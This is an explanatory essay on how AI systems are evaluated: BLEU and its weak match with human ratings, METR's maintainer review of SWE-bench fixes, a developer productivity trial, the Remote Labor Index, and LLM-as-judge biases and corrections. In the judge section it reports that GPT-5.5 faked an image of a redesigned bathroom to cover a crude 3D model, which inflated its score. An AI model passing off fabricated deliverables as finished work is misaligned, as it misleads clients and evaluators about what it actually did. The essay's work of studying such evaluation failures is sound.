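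"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" compared BLEU scores with human ratings for three commercial systems and two human translators. Each translated 500 sentences from Chinese, and 20 people rated a sample of the results. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for native English speakers and 0.96 for native Chinese speakers. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only five translators to compare and both humans were far ahead of the machines. The absolute scores also meant little, since they depended on the number of reference translations. The better human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

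BLEU gave translation researchers a scoring program they could run after every change to their systems, which speech researchers already had. Within a few years, translation researchers were also tuning their systems directly to raise BLEU scores. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translations based on BLEU scores without showing any example translations.

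BLEU does not check the order in which matching sequences appear, so anyone can cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words fail to match a reference and shuffle the pieces without lowering its score. One machine-translated sentence of 18 words and punctuation marks contained 10 matching pairs. Cutting it between the other pairs leaves 8 pieces, so at least 8! = 40,320 arrangements would score no lower than the original.

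In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU, an automatic score. Across the seven entries with both human and BLEU scores, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry preserved. When Callison-Burch and colleagues left out the misranked entry, that figure rose to 87%.

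That entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-generated phrases and edited the result. The other six came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same collection of translations, and developers had tuned most of them to score well on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues then found that BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a fully automatic system built on hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems translating from French.

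Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that researchers could still use BLEU to track small changes to one system or to compare systems of the same type, but not to compare systems that work in very different ways. This is a serious limitation for a field that hopes to find better methods through contests. Researchers might have abandoned new approaches because BLEU did not improve, and Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that some past failures should be re-examined.

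Researchers proposed many replacements. Meteor (2005) gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word, although Callison-Burch and colleagues thought it too measured similarity only roughly. Later metrics use neural networks trained on human ratings of translations.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The unit tests in SWE-bench can pass a repair that differs from the reference solution, but they check only some of what matters about it. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the unit tests with maintainers' standards.

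METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

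The adjustment makes the size of the gap uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. To check that the maintainers were not just being too strict, METR also tried counting any change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. By this looser standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

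METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises. Better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers worked without the project's usual automatic checks and might have recognised an old change written by a human.

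METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This assumption may be wrong, since OpenAI's audit found many tests that fail correct fixes. But when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for 27 issues, they found valid fixes for only one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

Weak evidence suggests that the gap was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, well within the margin of error. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for models from late 2026.

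### Developers with and without AI tools

Even an acceptable change may take a developer longer to get from a model than to write by hand. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They first predicted how long each task would take. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it, and the researchers calculated:

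change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Fixing the tasks beforehand was important because earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, which a developer with an AI tool can increase by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Specialists in economics and machine learning, who knew the study's design, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

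Screen recordings and interviews gave some clues to the cause of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. They also knew things about their projects that the tools did not use. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or to programmers working on unfamiliar code. METR later noted that the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, which helps explain why the slowdown surprised people.

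The trial ran from February to June 2025, and its result is out of date as a description of AI tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR had these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
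| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who gained most from it were less likely to take part. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

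Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first half to the trial, the researchers will measure 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real benefit, but it doesn't know how far below they are. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did something else in the meantime, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

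Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the 2025 result is a reason to treat their answers with care. In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The survey and the trial could both be right, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the developers' mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group.

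### Paid work judged by people

Unit tests can check code, but nobody can write one for an engagement ring or an advertising video. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges instead. According to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of over 25 hours each, and are worth more than $140,000 in total.

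An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in 2025, the best agent successfully completed six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much better results in July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a comparison that included its new Claude Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reproduces that comparison.

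| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Chance in the choice of projects could easily explain the one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but not Fable 5.2's lead. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better tools around the models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and had a second agent criticise the work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, compared with an average of nearly $600 for the human professional.

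This fast progress on work that no program can check complicates the idea that AI improves quickly only where there is an automatic score. Models may have improved here through practice on checkable tasks, since skill with software helps with design as well as programming. The index cannot separate that explanation from others, such as developers training models directly on design work.

In the July results, the agents did not succeed less often on projects that had taken humans longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizon assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people, so it fits the index badly, although it works reasonably well for programming.

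Hinchcliffe points out that a rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace 41.3% of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make a related objection to the Remote Labor Index and to GDPval, an OpenAI test in which industry experts grade work on professional tasks. They expect scores on both to rise as AI becomes more useful. But the tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which colleague has the files. A model could therefore do very well on either test without being able to take over a whole job.

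Epoch AI tried to include more of that difficulty by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. None did the work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

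The 65% is an average over a list of requirements, so a model can earn most of the points even if one serious mistake makes its report unpublishable. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, which is closer to how a client decides whether to pay. Partial scores are more useful to a developer checking whether the next version is an improvement. Epoch's test covers the work of only one small research organisation, so results might be quite different for a law firm or a hospital.

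Human evaluators have to be paid, and their evaluations are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which relied on experts to test models on decisions that European executives face, describes this difficulty. Another group of experts would give somewhat different scores. When a new model comes out, the original experts may no longer be available, and comparing it fairly with the old models could mean repeating the whole study.

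### Models as judges

Developers who release a new version every few weeks cannot wait for a panel of experts, so many use a language model as the judge instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the practice. Its questions were open-ended and had no reference answers, which ruled out metrics like BLEU. The judging model could either choose between two answers or score a single answer. Comparing every pair of models scales poorly, since ten models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but the scores are more likely to shift when the judge changes.

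Models used as judges are biased toward features of an answer that have little to do with its quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 such biases, including biases toward longer answers and answers in a particular position. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer judges may do better on the same test.

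More recently, the Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index and compared it with the human evaluators. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it agreed with people about four older models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then tested it on two newer models.

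| Models | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it made the newer ones look two to three times as good as they were. A little arithmetic shows what changed. If b is the share of good work, p the share of good work that the judge accepts and f the share of bad work that it accepts, then

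judge's score = p × b + f × (1 − b)

The judge cannot have accepted much more than 3% of the older models' bad deliverables, or the scores it gave them would have been higher. It must have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad deliverables, even if it accepted every good one. The judge was therefore about four times as likely to accept bad work from the new model as from the old ones, presumably because the bad work had become more polished. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, when its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file in the right software.

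If p and f were the same for every model, and the judge accepted good work more often than bad, the ranking would always be right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not work for another, so comparing two models is riskier than scoring one.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge's own answers are the key for 100 yes/no questions, and the judge is right on 80. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B on the same 80 and 15 more. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a model loses a point whenever it is right. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

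Real models behave less neatly, but the problem also occurred in practice. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, 79% of them were correct, yet the resulting ranking put the ten best models badly out of order.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with people most of the time and still rank models wrongly, so the agreement rate that evaluators often cite is not enough to defend it. If agreement is 85% for each of two models, the errors could all raise one model's score and all lower the other's. In that worst case, the judge can be trusted to rank the two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. For models two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%. Errors are rarely that one-sided, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether they are. OpenAI reported that the automatic grader for GDPval agreed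 with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another, and called it "not a full substitute" for them.

Evaluators can correct a judge's average by having experts grade a small random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 answers. Experts also grade 200 answers and accept 52% of them, where the judge accepts 62%. The judge is about 10 points too generous, so the corrected estimate for the model is 50%. In general:

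estimate = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average on the shared sample)

This removes the bias, but the 200 expert verdicts still limit the precision. The judge's contribution depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts' on the same answers. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible weighting, the estimate is as precise as one based on 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many expert verdicts alone. That is a third more expert verdicts for a correlation of 0.5, and about five times as many for a correlation of 0.9.

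Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert verdicts an evaluator needs. An evaluator who would have needed 400 verdicts still needs at least 200, however many answers the judge grades. The saving is limited because when such a judge disagrees with a strong model, the judge is often wrong. In experiments on MMLU and the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

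A judge could save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge might be more accurate than the model it grades. The Center for AI Safety does not expect this to help much with freelance projects. An agent that cannot use the design software well enough to do a project will also have trouble using it to check someone else's work.
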